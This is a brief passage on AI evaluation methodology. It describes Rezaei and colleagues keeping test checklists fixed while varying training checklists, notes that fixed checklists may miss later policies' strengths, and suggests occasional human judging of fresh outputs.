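Rezaei and colleagues instead changed the training checklists but kept the test checklists fixed. This makes scores comparable over time, but fixed checklists may not cover the strengths of later policies. A developer could track progress with the fixed checklists and occasionally have people judge fresh outputs to check whether the newest policy's scores are still fair.
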